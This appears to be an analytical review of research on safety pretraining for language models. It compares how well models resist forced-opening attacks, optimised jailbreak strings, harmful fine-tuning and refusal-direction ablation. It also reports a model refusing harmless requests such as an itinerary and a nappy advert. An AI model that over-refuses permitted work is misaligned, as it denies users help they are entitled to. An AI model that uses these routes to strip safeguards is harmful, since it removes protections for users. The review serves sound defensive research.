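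But the two models differed in more than the timing of the tags. The 8% matches the result for the full SafeLM recipe, so the early-tagged model probably also had the rewritten pages, refusals and moral articles. The paper describes the other model's pretraining as standard, so that model presumably had none of this data.

Their other results give a rough idea of how much this matters. Without any tags, the three datasets lowered the ASR from 38.8% to 20.0%, or by 18.8 points. The gap between the early-tagged and late-tagged models is about 22 points. If the datasets had lowered the late-tagged model's ASR by the same number of points, only about 3 points would be left for the tags to explain. If they had instead lowered it by the same proportion, the late-tagged model would have ended at

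$$30\% \times \frac{20.0}{38.8} \approx 15\%$$

which leaves about 7 points. Even this remainder could have another cause, because the description of the experiment doesn't mention whether the late-tagged model used SafeBeam, the decoding method that produces much of the tag's benefit. The missing control is a model pretrained on all three datasets, with tags only in instruction tuning and SafeBeam for generation.

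### Verdicts in one stage or both

Li and colleagues, who developed Safety Reflection Pretraining, isolated the effect of the labels much better. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on the same 100 billion tokens of web text and the same instruction data, varying only whether each stage included safety verdicts. The table shows how often the models complied when the researchers forced them to begin a harmful answer or added an optimised string to the request.

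| Stages with verdicts | Forced opening | Optimised string |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 1.6% |

Most of the protection came from post-training. Verdicts in post-training alone lowered the success rate of the forced-opening attack by 47 points, and adding them to pretraining lowered it by another 10. The addition is still worthwhile because it stops more than half of the attacks that succeed after post-training alone.

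The second row counts against the idea that what a model learns early is hard to lose. Before instruction tuning, the base model with verdicts completed 2.9% of harmful openings, compared with 9.9% for a base model without them. The model had practised writing verdicts over 100 billion tokens, but a much shorter stage of ordinary instruction tuning taught it to answer without them, and the protection disappeared.

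Early verdicts also made the model better at judging replies. With verdicts in both stages, it recognised 91.2% of unsafe replies (its recall), compared with 80.4% with verdicts in post-training only. Its precision was lower, at 94.9% compared with 97.8%. For every 100 unsafe replies in the test, it wrongly flagged about 5 safe ones, compared with about 2 with verdicts in post-training only. Some of the higher recall may therefore come from writing "Unsafe" more readily. This is probably not the whole explanation, because F1, which combines precision and recall, was also higher with early verdicts, at 93.0% compared with 88.2%.

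The difference was larger in the artificial medical world. A forged "Safe" verdict at the start of the reply succeeded 44.2% of the time against a model that had learned verdicts only in post-training, and 7.6% of the time against one that had learned them in both pretraining and post-training. In the harder version, the figures were 64.2% and 16.8%.

Here too, the early-trained model had far more verdicts in its training data. Li and colleagues attribute its better judgment to the much broader range of text in the pretraining corpus. That explanation supports using many varied labels, and only indirectly supports adding them early. A developer could test this explanation by adding verdicts to a few billion tokens of varied web text at the end of pretraining.

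Model size may matter even more for whether early labels are worth using. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with models of 135 million, 360 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. At every size, the models with verdicts in both stages resisted attacks best. They also classified text best, but the gap narrowed because the late-trained models improved quickly as they grew. Larger models seem to need fewer examples to learn what counts as unsafe. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models may need verdicts only in a later part of the pretraining text. The results don't show whether the gap would close completely in a model a hundred times larger, but the trend gives no reason to expect it to widen.

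### The best time to start

Sam and colleagues compared four models that received the SafeLM data from the start of pretraining, from 20% of the way through, from 60%, or never. The models read only safe pages until this data was introduced. All four later went through the same instruction tuning, which included refusals, so the model that never received the SafeLM data is the closest in the study to one with safety training only in fine-tuning. It was the least safe of the four when tested as a base model with ordinary decoding.

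Among the other three, the best starting time depended on how the researchers generated text:

| Test | Best start, ordinary decoding | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After school mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Optimised attack strings | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

SafeBeam relies on the model's predictions of the harmfulness tag. Including tags from the start gives the model more training in predicting them, and Sam and colleagues suggest that this makes the predicted probabilities more reliable.

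Ordinary decoding doesn't use that skill. It depends on which words the model assigns high probability, and Sam and colleagues suspect that safety data can come too early in training to shape those probabilities well. A model that is still learning basic language might pick up shallow rules, such as refusing whenever certain words appear, while one that can already interpret the text could connect the safety data to what it has learned. Another possible reason is that tagged pages keep their harmful wording, so starting earlier gives the model more training in predicting harmful text as well as tags, and only SafeBeam uses the tags to make the output safer.

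The last row of the table doesn't fit the first explanation well. If more practice makes the tag's probabilities more reliable, SafeBeam should resist the optimised strings best in the model that had tags from the start, but it did better when tags were introduced later. Perhaps reliability on ordinary text differs from reliability under attack, but the study has no experiment that separates the two.

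Another problem is that the models see different amounts of safety data. If its share stays constant once it begins, a model that starts seeing it at 0% of training sees 1.25 times as much as one that starts at 20%, and 2.5 times as much as one that starts at 60%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that more safety data did not consistently produce a safer model, so timing must matter too.

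That reply rules out the simplest alternative, that more safety data is always better. But there could also be a best amount, as the Harvard researchers found for 4chan text. In the timing study, models that start later see less safety data, so the peak at a 20% start could equally be a peak at 80% of the full amount. The researchers could separate the two by giving every model the same total amount of safety data, at a higher concentration for those that start later.

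The differences between neighbouring starting times may also be partly chance. The error bands for ordinary decoding come from sampling each model's answers five times, so they don't measure how much two models pretrained the same way would differ. SafeBeam always gives the same answer, so its results have no error bands.

### What remains after post-training

The case for early labels depends on pretraining having effects that post-training does not erase. The best evidence for this in larger models comes from Tice and colleagues, who trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with added documents about AI systems behaving well or badly. These documents are not harm labels, so the study is more relevant to whether the effects of pretraining last than to whether labels work.

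The documents' influence lasted through post-training. Tice and colleagues also tested when the documents work best by adding them only in midtraining (the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining) or only in an extra billion tokens at the very end. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action. The figures after post-training are for questions without a system prompt.

| When the documents appeared | Good AI, base model | Good AI, after post-training | Bad AI, base model | Bad AI, after post-training |
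|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 44.7% | 34.9% | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Extra billion tokens at the end | 0.9% | 15.2% | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Documents added late changed the base models most, for better and for worse, but post-training also undid more of that change. During post-training, the model with good documents at the very end went from 0.9% to 15.2%, while the one with good documents throughout rose only from 9.2% to 13.2%. This seems to favour starting early, since the effect was weaker at first but lasted better.

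The amounts of data again differ, but here the difference makes the late results more impressive. The model given documents throughout training saw about 5.5 billion tokens of them, while the late models saw 500 million each. The model given documents only at the very end still came within two points of the one given them throughout, with less than a tenth of the data. When both were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, their results were nearly equal, at 9.4% for the late model and 9.3% for the other. A developer with a finished base model could therefore get most of the benefit without pretraining again.

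It is harder to explain why midtraining did worse than the extra billion tokens, since both used the same amount of synthetic text. The documents made up half of the extra billion tokens but only 1% of midtraining, so density may matter as well as timing. With only one training run per model, the difference could also be due to chance. Even the training that the study calls late came before post-training, so no model received similar lessons only after instruction tuning.

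Their post-training was also an easy test of whether the documents' effects would last. Its safety examples dealt mostly with misuse and toxicity and hardly touched on deception or power-seeking, so it was unlikely to overwrite what the models had learned from the documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested a case in which later training works against the earlier training, using models of up to 110 billion parameters.

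Researchers trained the largest model on 190 million tokens of documents about AI dispatchers that choose crews for trading ships according to a charter of rules, even when another crew is cheaper. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, to favour profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before.

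In another test, fine-tuning examples covered five of the charter's seven rules. A model that had never read about the charter learned those five from the examples alone, so the documents about the charter added nothing for those rules. For the two rules that the examples left out, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in one with 27 billion parameters.

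These documents came at the end of pretraining and described rules in a made-up world, so labels repeated over a whole corpus might be harder to override. Still, the experiment suggests a limit to the results of Tice and colleagues. What a model learns before post-training can fill gaps that post-training leaves, but a small amount of contrary fine-tuning data can override it.

### Whether a model can surpass its labeller

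A developer who labels trillions of tokens will need a labeller much smaller than the model being trained. If the model can only copy that labeller, it will judge harm no better than the labeller does, however capable it becomes at other tasks.

Whether it can do better depends on the kind of mistakes the labeller makes. Suppose that the labeller misses a share $m$ of unsafe passages and wrongly flags a share $f$ of safe ones, and that these mistakes fall at random. A model that predicts the labels as well as possible would then learn

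$$P(\text{labelled unsafe} \mid \text{passage}) = \begin{cases} 1 - m & \text{if the passage is unsafe} \\ f & \text{if it is safe} \end{cases}$$

With $m = 9\%$ and $f = 4\%$, the model would give "Unsafe" a probability of 91% after every unsafe passage and 4% after every safe one. If it always wrote the more likely verdict, it would never be wrong, even though it had learned from thousands of wrong labels. This is because random mistakes in the labels cancel out over many similar passages.

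Systematic labeling errors don't cancel out. If a toxicity classifier flags every passage that mentions gay people, a model trained on its labels will learn the same bias, and more data labeled this way will reinforce it.

None of the studies set out to test whether the model surpassed its labeller, but Li and colleagues report two figures that allow a rough comparison. Their 0.6-billion-parameter labeller recognised 91.3% of unsafe replies, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model that learned from it recognised 91.2%, apparently on the same benchmarks. On this measure, the early verdicts brought the model up to its labeller's level but no further. These figures are averages, though, so the model may have corrected some of the labeller's mistakes while making new ones.

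This near-tie also suggests that a provider could more cheaply run the small classifier on every reply and catch about as many unsafe ones without changing the pretraining data. The built-in verdicts remove the need for a second model, but a provider who already screens replies may gain little from them.

The other studies are less informative on this question. Korbak and colleagues used the same labeller to label the training data and grade the models, so a model that corrected the labeller's mistakes would lose points. Maini and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter labeller to teach a 1.7-billion-parameter model, whereas large developers have labellers smaller than the models they train. Their attack tests also measured whether models complied with harmful requests, not whether they recognised harm.

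*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) avoids the small teacher by having the base model write the documents and reasoning examples, for both safety-related and ordinary prompts. The model then trains on them before post-training. The material reflects what the model can already do, so it isn't limited to the judgment of a weaker classifier. But the model's systematic mistakes could also pass into the data.

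Researchers could test the question directly without another pretraining run. Human raters could find the wrong labels in a sample of the labeller's output, and researchers could then count how many of those passages the finished model classifies correctly. They should count passages in minority dialects or about minority groups separately, because the labeller's mistakes are most likely to be systematic there.

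## Whether safety survives attacks and further training

Early safety data costs far more than fine-tuning, and its supporters justify the expense mainly by arguing that the resulting safety lasts longer. They say post-training makes a model safe only on the surface, so attacks or further training can easily undo that safety. Maini and colleagues call their version of this argument the Outer Onion Hypothesis: post-training can remove risks near the surface of a model's behaviour, but not those the model absorbed early in pretraining. So far, SafeLM has held up well against harmless fine-tuning but much less well against deliberate attacks.

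### The charge that post-training is shallow

Li and colleagues, who developed Safety Reflection Pretraining, cite earlier work which found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model that begins with "I'm sorry" will usually go on to refuse, but a model that gets past the first few words without refusing tends to continue much as it would have before safety training. Other work they cite found that fine-tuning on as few as 10 harmful examples can undo a model's refusals. One theory also predicts that further training pulls a model back towards what it learned in pretraining.

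Even harmless data can have this effect. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that fine-tuning an assistant on mathematics rewards correct solutions but does not reward continuing to refuse harmful requests. Shang and colleagues add that post-training often changes a model's parameters only slightly, so later updates can overwrite the changes.

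Fine-tuning on harmless data doesn't always weaken refusals. In *Safe LoRA* (2024), attacks on Google's Gemma model succeeded 2.1% of the time before fine-tuning on dialogue summaries and 1.5% afterwards. The rate rose to 93.3% only when the training data included harmful examples. Most tests of SafeLM's durability use a single harmless dataset, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and other datasets might do more damage or less.

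### Harmless fine-tuning

Maini and colleagues measured ASR at three stages: in the base model, after instruction tuning with refusals, and after further training on GSM8K.

| Model | Base model | After safety tuning | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining, with SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

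After safety tuning, the three models looked almost equally safe. Further training on mathematics then undid most of that tuning in the ordinary model. The researchers call the loss of safety in the safety-pretrained models marginal, but without SafeBeam it was 22 points, compared with 37 for the ordinary model.

Each model ended up at 72% to 88% of its base model's rate. These ratios are rough, because the base models faced different prompts from the assistants, but they suggest that safety pretraining did little to make the later safety tuning last. It made the base model safer, and the assistant fell back towards that safer base, which fits the onion picture quite well.

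Shang and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with the released SafeLM assistant and SmolLM2, the standard model of the same design, which they had given safety post-training on the same data. They then trained both models on GSM8K for one epoch. SafeLM's average attack success rate on four sets of harmful requests rose from 0.16% to 0.80%, and SmolLM2's rose from 2.58% to 14.16%. SmolLM2's rate rose on all four sets, while SafeLM's rose on only two.

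These rates are much lower than the original ones, although both studies used the same four sets. Shang and colleagues' attack was probably milder, because they fine-tuned with a low learning rate, which limits how far each update moves the parameters, and always had the model choose its most likely next token. The released model's file name from locuslab suggests that it never learned the harmfulness tag. If so, neither the tag nor SafeBeam can explain why SafeLM's rate stayed so low.

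SmolLM2 is also much more capable than SafeLM, having trained on 18 times as much text, and a weak model may fail to give a harmful answer because it answers badly. But weakness can't be the whole explanation, because Maini and colleagues' ordinary model had the same short training as SafeLM and still reached 38.8%.

Part of SafeLM's advantage may come from refusing too much, because a model that readily refuses harmless requests will also look safer on harmful ones. Li and colleagues gave several assistants 300 everyday requests. SafeLM gave helpful answers to 88.7% of them, compared with 93.7% for their own ordinary model. It declined to write an itinerary for Japan in a Shakespearean style, calling the style culturally inappropriate, and it refused to help advertise a nappy. On IFEval, which checks whether replies follow instructions such as a required format, SafeLM scored 13.1% and the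 ordinary model 27.4%. Li and colleagues attribute this gap to over-refusal too. The two assistants had different instruction tuning, so pretraining may not be the cause of these differences.

Nevertheless, the best evidence for safety pretraining comes from harmless fine-tuning. Two groups found the same advantage with different settings, and Sam and colleagues found that the benefits of starting early were clearest at this stage. But according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, no reliable method can certify that a model will stay safe after fine-tuning, so developers should rerun the same safety tests after every update.

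### Hostile inputs

If safety pretraining changed more than the first few tokens of an answer, it should still help when an attacker forces the model to begin its answer by complying. Li and colleagues tested this on SafeLM and on their own 1.7-billion-parameter models. They also added optimised strings to requests from two collections, AdvBench and DirectHarm4. The table shows the share of harmful replies.

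| Model | Forced opening | Optimised string, AdvBench | Optimised string, DirectHarm4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.2% | 35.7% | 21.2% |
| SafeLM | 60.9% | 23.6% | 24.9% |
| Safety verdicts | 7.5% | 1.6% | 2.9% |
| Safety verdicts with hints | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.9% |

All the models tested on direct requests, including SafeLM, refused nearly all of them. Under attack, SafeLM did little better than the ordinary model, and on DirectHarm4 it did slightly worse. The reason may be that its refusal dialogues only show an assistant declining from the start, while the verdicts train a model to break off a harmful answer it has already begun.

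Training a model to recover from a harmful start doesn't seem to be enough by itself. Li and colleagues added examples of such recoveries to the ordinary model's instruction data as well, and it still usually complied.

The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, was also strict. Its instructions were to count a reply as harmful if it discusses the forbidden behaviour without firmly refusing, even if the reply is vague or incomplete. SafeLM was trained on lessons that discuss harmful subjects at length, so the judge may have marked some of its harmless explanations as harmful. This could hide some of SafeLM's advantage, but probably not much of it, since the printed examples include step-by-step advice on tax evasion.

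### Harmful fine-tuning

Attackers can also fine-tune a model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Shang and colleagues replaced a growing share of the GSM8K problems with such pairs and tested the models on 500 other harmful questions. The standard model's ASR was 57.4% with 10% harmful data, while SafeLM's was 23.2% with 20% and 40.8% with 40%.

These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because the questions and the judge were different. Even after further training on pure mathematics, the standard model scored 38.4% on this test, compared with 14.2% on the other four sets, so the same change in behaviour can look mild or severe depending on the test.

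SafeLM did far worse in the tests by Li and colleagues. After fine-tuning on a harmful dataset, both SafeLM and their ordinary model had an attack success rate (ASR) above 75%. SafeLM's ASR was still above 60% with SafeBeam. If the researchers used the released assistant, which apparently never learned the tag, SafeBeam had little signal to use.

SafeLM held up in the study that used more harmful data, so quantity doesn't explain why it failed in the other. Replacing 40% of GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training problems takes about 3,000 harmful examples, whereas Li and colleagues' dataset has 330. But Li and colleagues trained on those 330 several times, with only about 30 examples of the model's original instruction data mixed in. In the GSM8K study, most of the training text was always mathematics, and the updates were small. The lenient definition of harm probably also raised the harm rates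 in Li and colleagues' study, though it can't explain why SafeLM lost its lead over the ordinary model.

A company might accidentally include a small amount of harmful data in further training, for instance by using unfiltered customer conversations, and SafeLM seems to offer real protection in that case. It offers little protection against someone determined to remove the safeguards. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted much longer fine-tuning, probably because the attacker had to teach them facts they lacked, whereas SafeLM only has to be trained to stop refusing.

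### Verdicts without the provider's help

In the same tests, the model with safety verdicts had an ASR of 0% after fine-tuning on mathematics and 7% after harmful fine-tuning. But Li and colleagues assumed that a company runs the model on its own servers and controls any fine-tuning, so they could use two safeguards. They mixed a little of the original instruction data into the new training data, as they did for every model. They also ended each prompt with the marker that opens a verdict, so the model had to judge the request before answering it.

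Without these safeguards, the attack success rate rose to 20.75% after fine-tuning on mathematics and 79.5% after fine-tuning on harmful data. The new training data contains no verdicts, so the model learns to answer without writing them and loses the protection they provided. Anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded copy of the model can remove this protection, even by accident.

With the safeguards in place, a model that had learned to write verdicts only in post-training also withstood training on mathematics, but it quickly stopped writing them during harmful fine-tuning. The model trained to write verdicts since pretraining kept doing so for longer.

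Longer verdicts did not solve the problem. The version with hints about the next passage resisted hostile inputs almost perfectly, but its ASR rose from 0% to 33.5% after fine-tuning on mathematics without the safeguards. Harmless fine-tuning barely affects SafeLM, but forced openings defeat it easily. Resistance to one kind of attack is therefore poor evidence of resistance to another. The two methods could be combined by inserting verdicts into SafeLM's rewritten text, but neither group reports trying this.

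### Editing the refusal direction

People who download a model can also alter its activations while it runs. Refusals depend heavily on a few directions in those activations, so removing one can suppress refusals without any training. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) applied such an edit to six models from the SafeLM project, each pretrained on a different data mixture, and to four other open models. They gave every model 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after the edit. GPT-5 labelled each reply as a refusal or not, and on a sample of 200 replies its labels agreed closely with those of two people.

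Of the six models, the one trained with the full recipe, including tags, lost the fewest refusals after the edit. The models trained on rewritten pages plus either tags or refusal dialogues also lost fairly few. The model trained on rewritten pages alone refused harmful prompts most often before the edit, but much less often afterwards. The models trained on raw text or only on the safest pages also lost refusals. All six models rarely refused harmless prompts.

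Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that a mixture of safety data spreads the safety signal over many directions, so removing one direction does less damage. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how the signal was spread. They also conclude that training on refusals alone is easy to neutralise, although none of the six models was trained on refusal dialogues without also being trained on rewritten pages.

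The evidence is weak in other ways. The study reports its counts only in charts, without error bars. With 50 prompts, the margin of error on a rate near 50% is about ±14 percentage points. The file names suggest that the full-recipe model received a later version of instruction tuning than the others, which could account for some of its advantage. One of the researchers, Sachin Goyal, had helped develop SafeLM.

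Counting refusals is also a poor measure of harm. GPT-5 had to label any attempt to fulfil a request as a non-refusal, even a partial one, so a vague or useless answer counted the same as a dangerous one. And Qwen3, an ordinary open model, lost no refusals after the edit. The edit may have missed the direction that Qwen3 uses to refuse, and it could have missed the full-recipe model's direction too. The result justifies testing tags further, but doesn't establish that they protect a model from someone who can edit it.

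### Passing SafeLM's robustness to other models

Pretraining a new model for safety is expensive, so Shang and colleagues tried to transfer SafeLM's robustness to models that had already finished ordinary pretraining. They used distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to match the predictions of another (the teacher). The student continues prompts taken from SafeLM's own rewritten pages, refusals and moral articles. At each position in the student's text, the base version of SafeLM gives its probabilities for the next token, and training pushes down

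$$\sum_{l} \sum_{v} p_l(v) \log \frac{p_l(v)}{q_l(v)}$$

where $p_l(v)$ is the probability that the student gives to token $v$ at position $l$, and $q_l(v)$ is the teacher's. Suppose the student gives a harmful word a probability of 50% and SafeLM gives it 1%. That word adds $0.5 \log 50 \approx 2.0$ to the sum. If the probabilities were the other way round, the word would add about −0.04. The training therefore acts mostly on words that the student favours and SafeLM does not.

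Ordinary instruction tuning on the same student, weighted at 30%, preserves its other abilities. The table compares this method with two variants and with ordinary safety post-training. All the students started from SmolLM2.

| Safety training | Who writes the text | ASR before mathematics | ASR after mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training only | | 2.58% | 14.16% |
| Distillation from a post-trained teacher | Student | 1.78% | 15.82% |
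| Distillation from SafeLM | Teacher | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| Distillation from SafeLM | Student | 0.16% | 5.16% |

The student in the last row kept SmolLM2's general ability and lost much less of its safety than the others, though it did not match SafeLM's 0.80%. The student trained on SafeLM's own text looked almost as safe before the mathematics training, but afterward it did no better than post-training alone. It had seen only text that SafeLM would write, so it never learned how SafeLM would continue from the student's own mistakes.

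The transfer worked less well for larger models from another family. Those models split text into different tokens, so the researchers had to match up stretches of text before comparing probabilities.

| Student | Post-training only, after mathematics | Distilled from SafeLM, after mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.74% | 11.57% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.66% | 11.86% |

Almost all of the 8-billion-parameter model's improvement came from one of the four sets of requests, where the attack success rate was 10% instead of 28%. On another set, the distilled model did slightly worse. With only one model per method, this is weak evidence that a small teacher can protect a much larger student.

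Harmful fine-tuning also removed the benefit of distillation. With 10% harmful data, the distilled SmolLM2 had an attack success rate of 51.0%, compared with 57.4% for the post-trained one. At 20% and above, the two models did not clearly differ. SafeLM itself remained much safer at those levels, so the distilled model had gained only part of its robustness.

Two further experiments suggest that the approach isn't limited to chat models. In the first, a model that reads both images and text was distilled from SafeLM and then fine-tuned on science questions. Its attack success rate was 8.8%, compared with 33.3% after ordinary safety training and the same fine-tuning. In the second, a 7-billion-parameter student learned from a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model. After mathematics training, its score on hazardous biology rose from 31.3% to 32.0%, while the score of a model with conventional unlearning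 rose from 28.1% to 36.3%. This is a mild test, because mathematics training isn't designed to restore knowledge of hazardous biology.

### What late transfer says about early training

SmolLM2 was trained on 11 trillion tokens of ordinary web text before it was distilled from SafeLM, so a model can evidently acquire a good part of this robustness to harmless fine-tuning late. This weakens the onion hypothesis, because the distillation should have failed if safety had to be present from the start to survive such fine-tuning. It also makes safety pretraining more useful, since one developer could pay for a safety-pretrained teacher and others could reuse it.

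Shang and colleagues conclude that the teacher must have had safety pretraining. Their experiment gives some support to this, because the same kind of distillation brought no benefit with a post-trained teacher. But unlike SafeLM, that teacher had started as the same model as the student and learned from the same instruction data, so it may have had little to add. SafeLM was the only safety-pretrained teacher available to them.

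Other late defences don't need such a teacher. In *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* (2024), a model fine-tuned on 10,000 harmful examples had an attack success rate of 3.46% with SafetyLock and 62.31% without it. The researchers apply SafetyLock after fine-tuning, so it restores safety rather than making it last. A provider can apply it to its customers' models but can't make someone who downloaded the weights do the same.

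The comparison also doesn't show whether the student model needs a teacher. Shang and colleagues could have continued training SmolLM2 directly on SafeLM's rewritten pages, refusals and moral articles, with the same amount of instruction tuning. If that worked as well as distillation, the benefit would come from the data, and a developer could get it by training a finished base model on that data, without anyone having to pretrain a safe model first.
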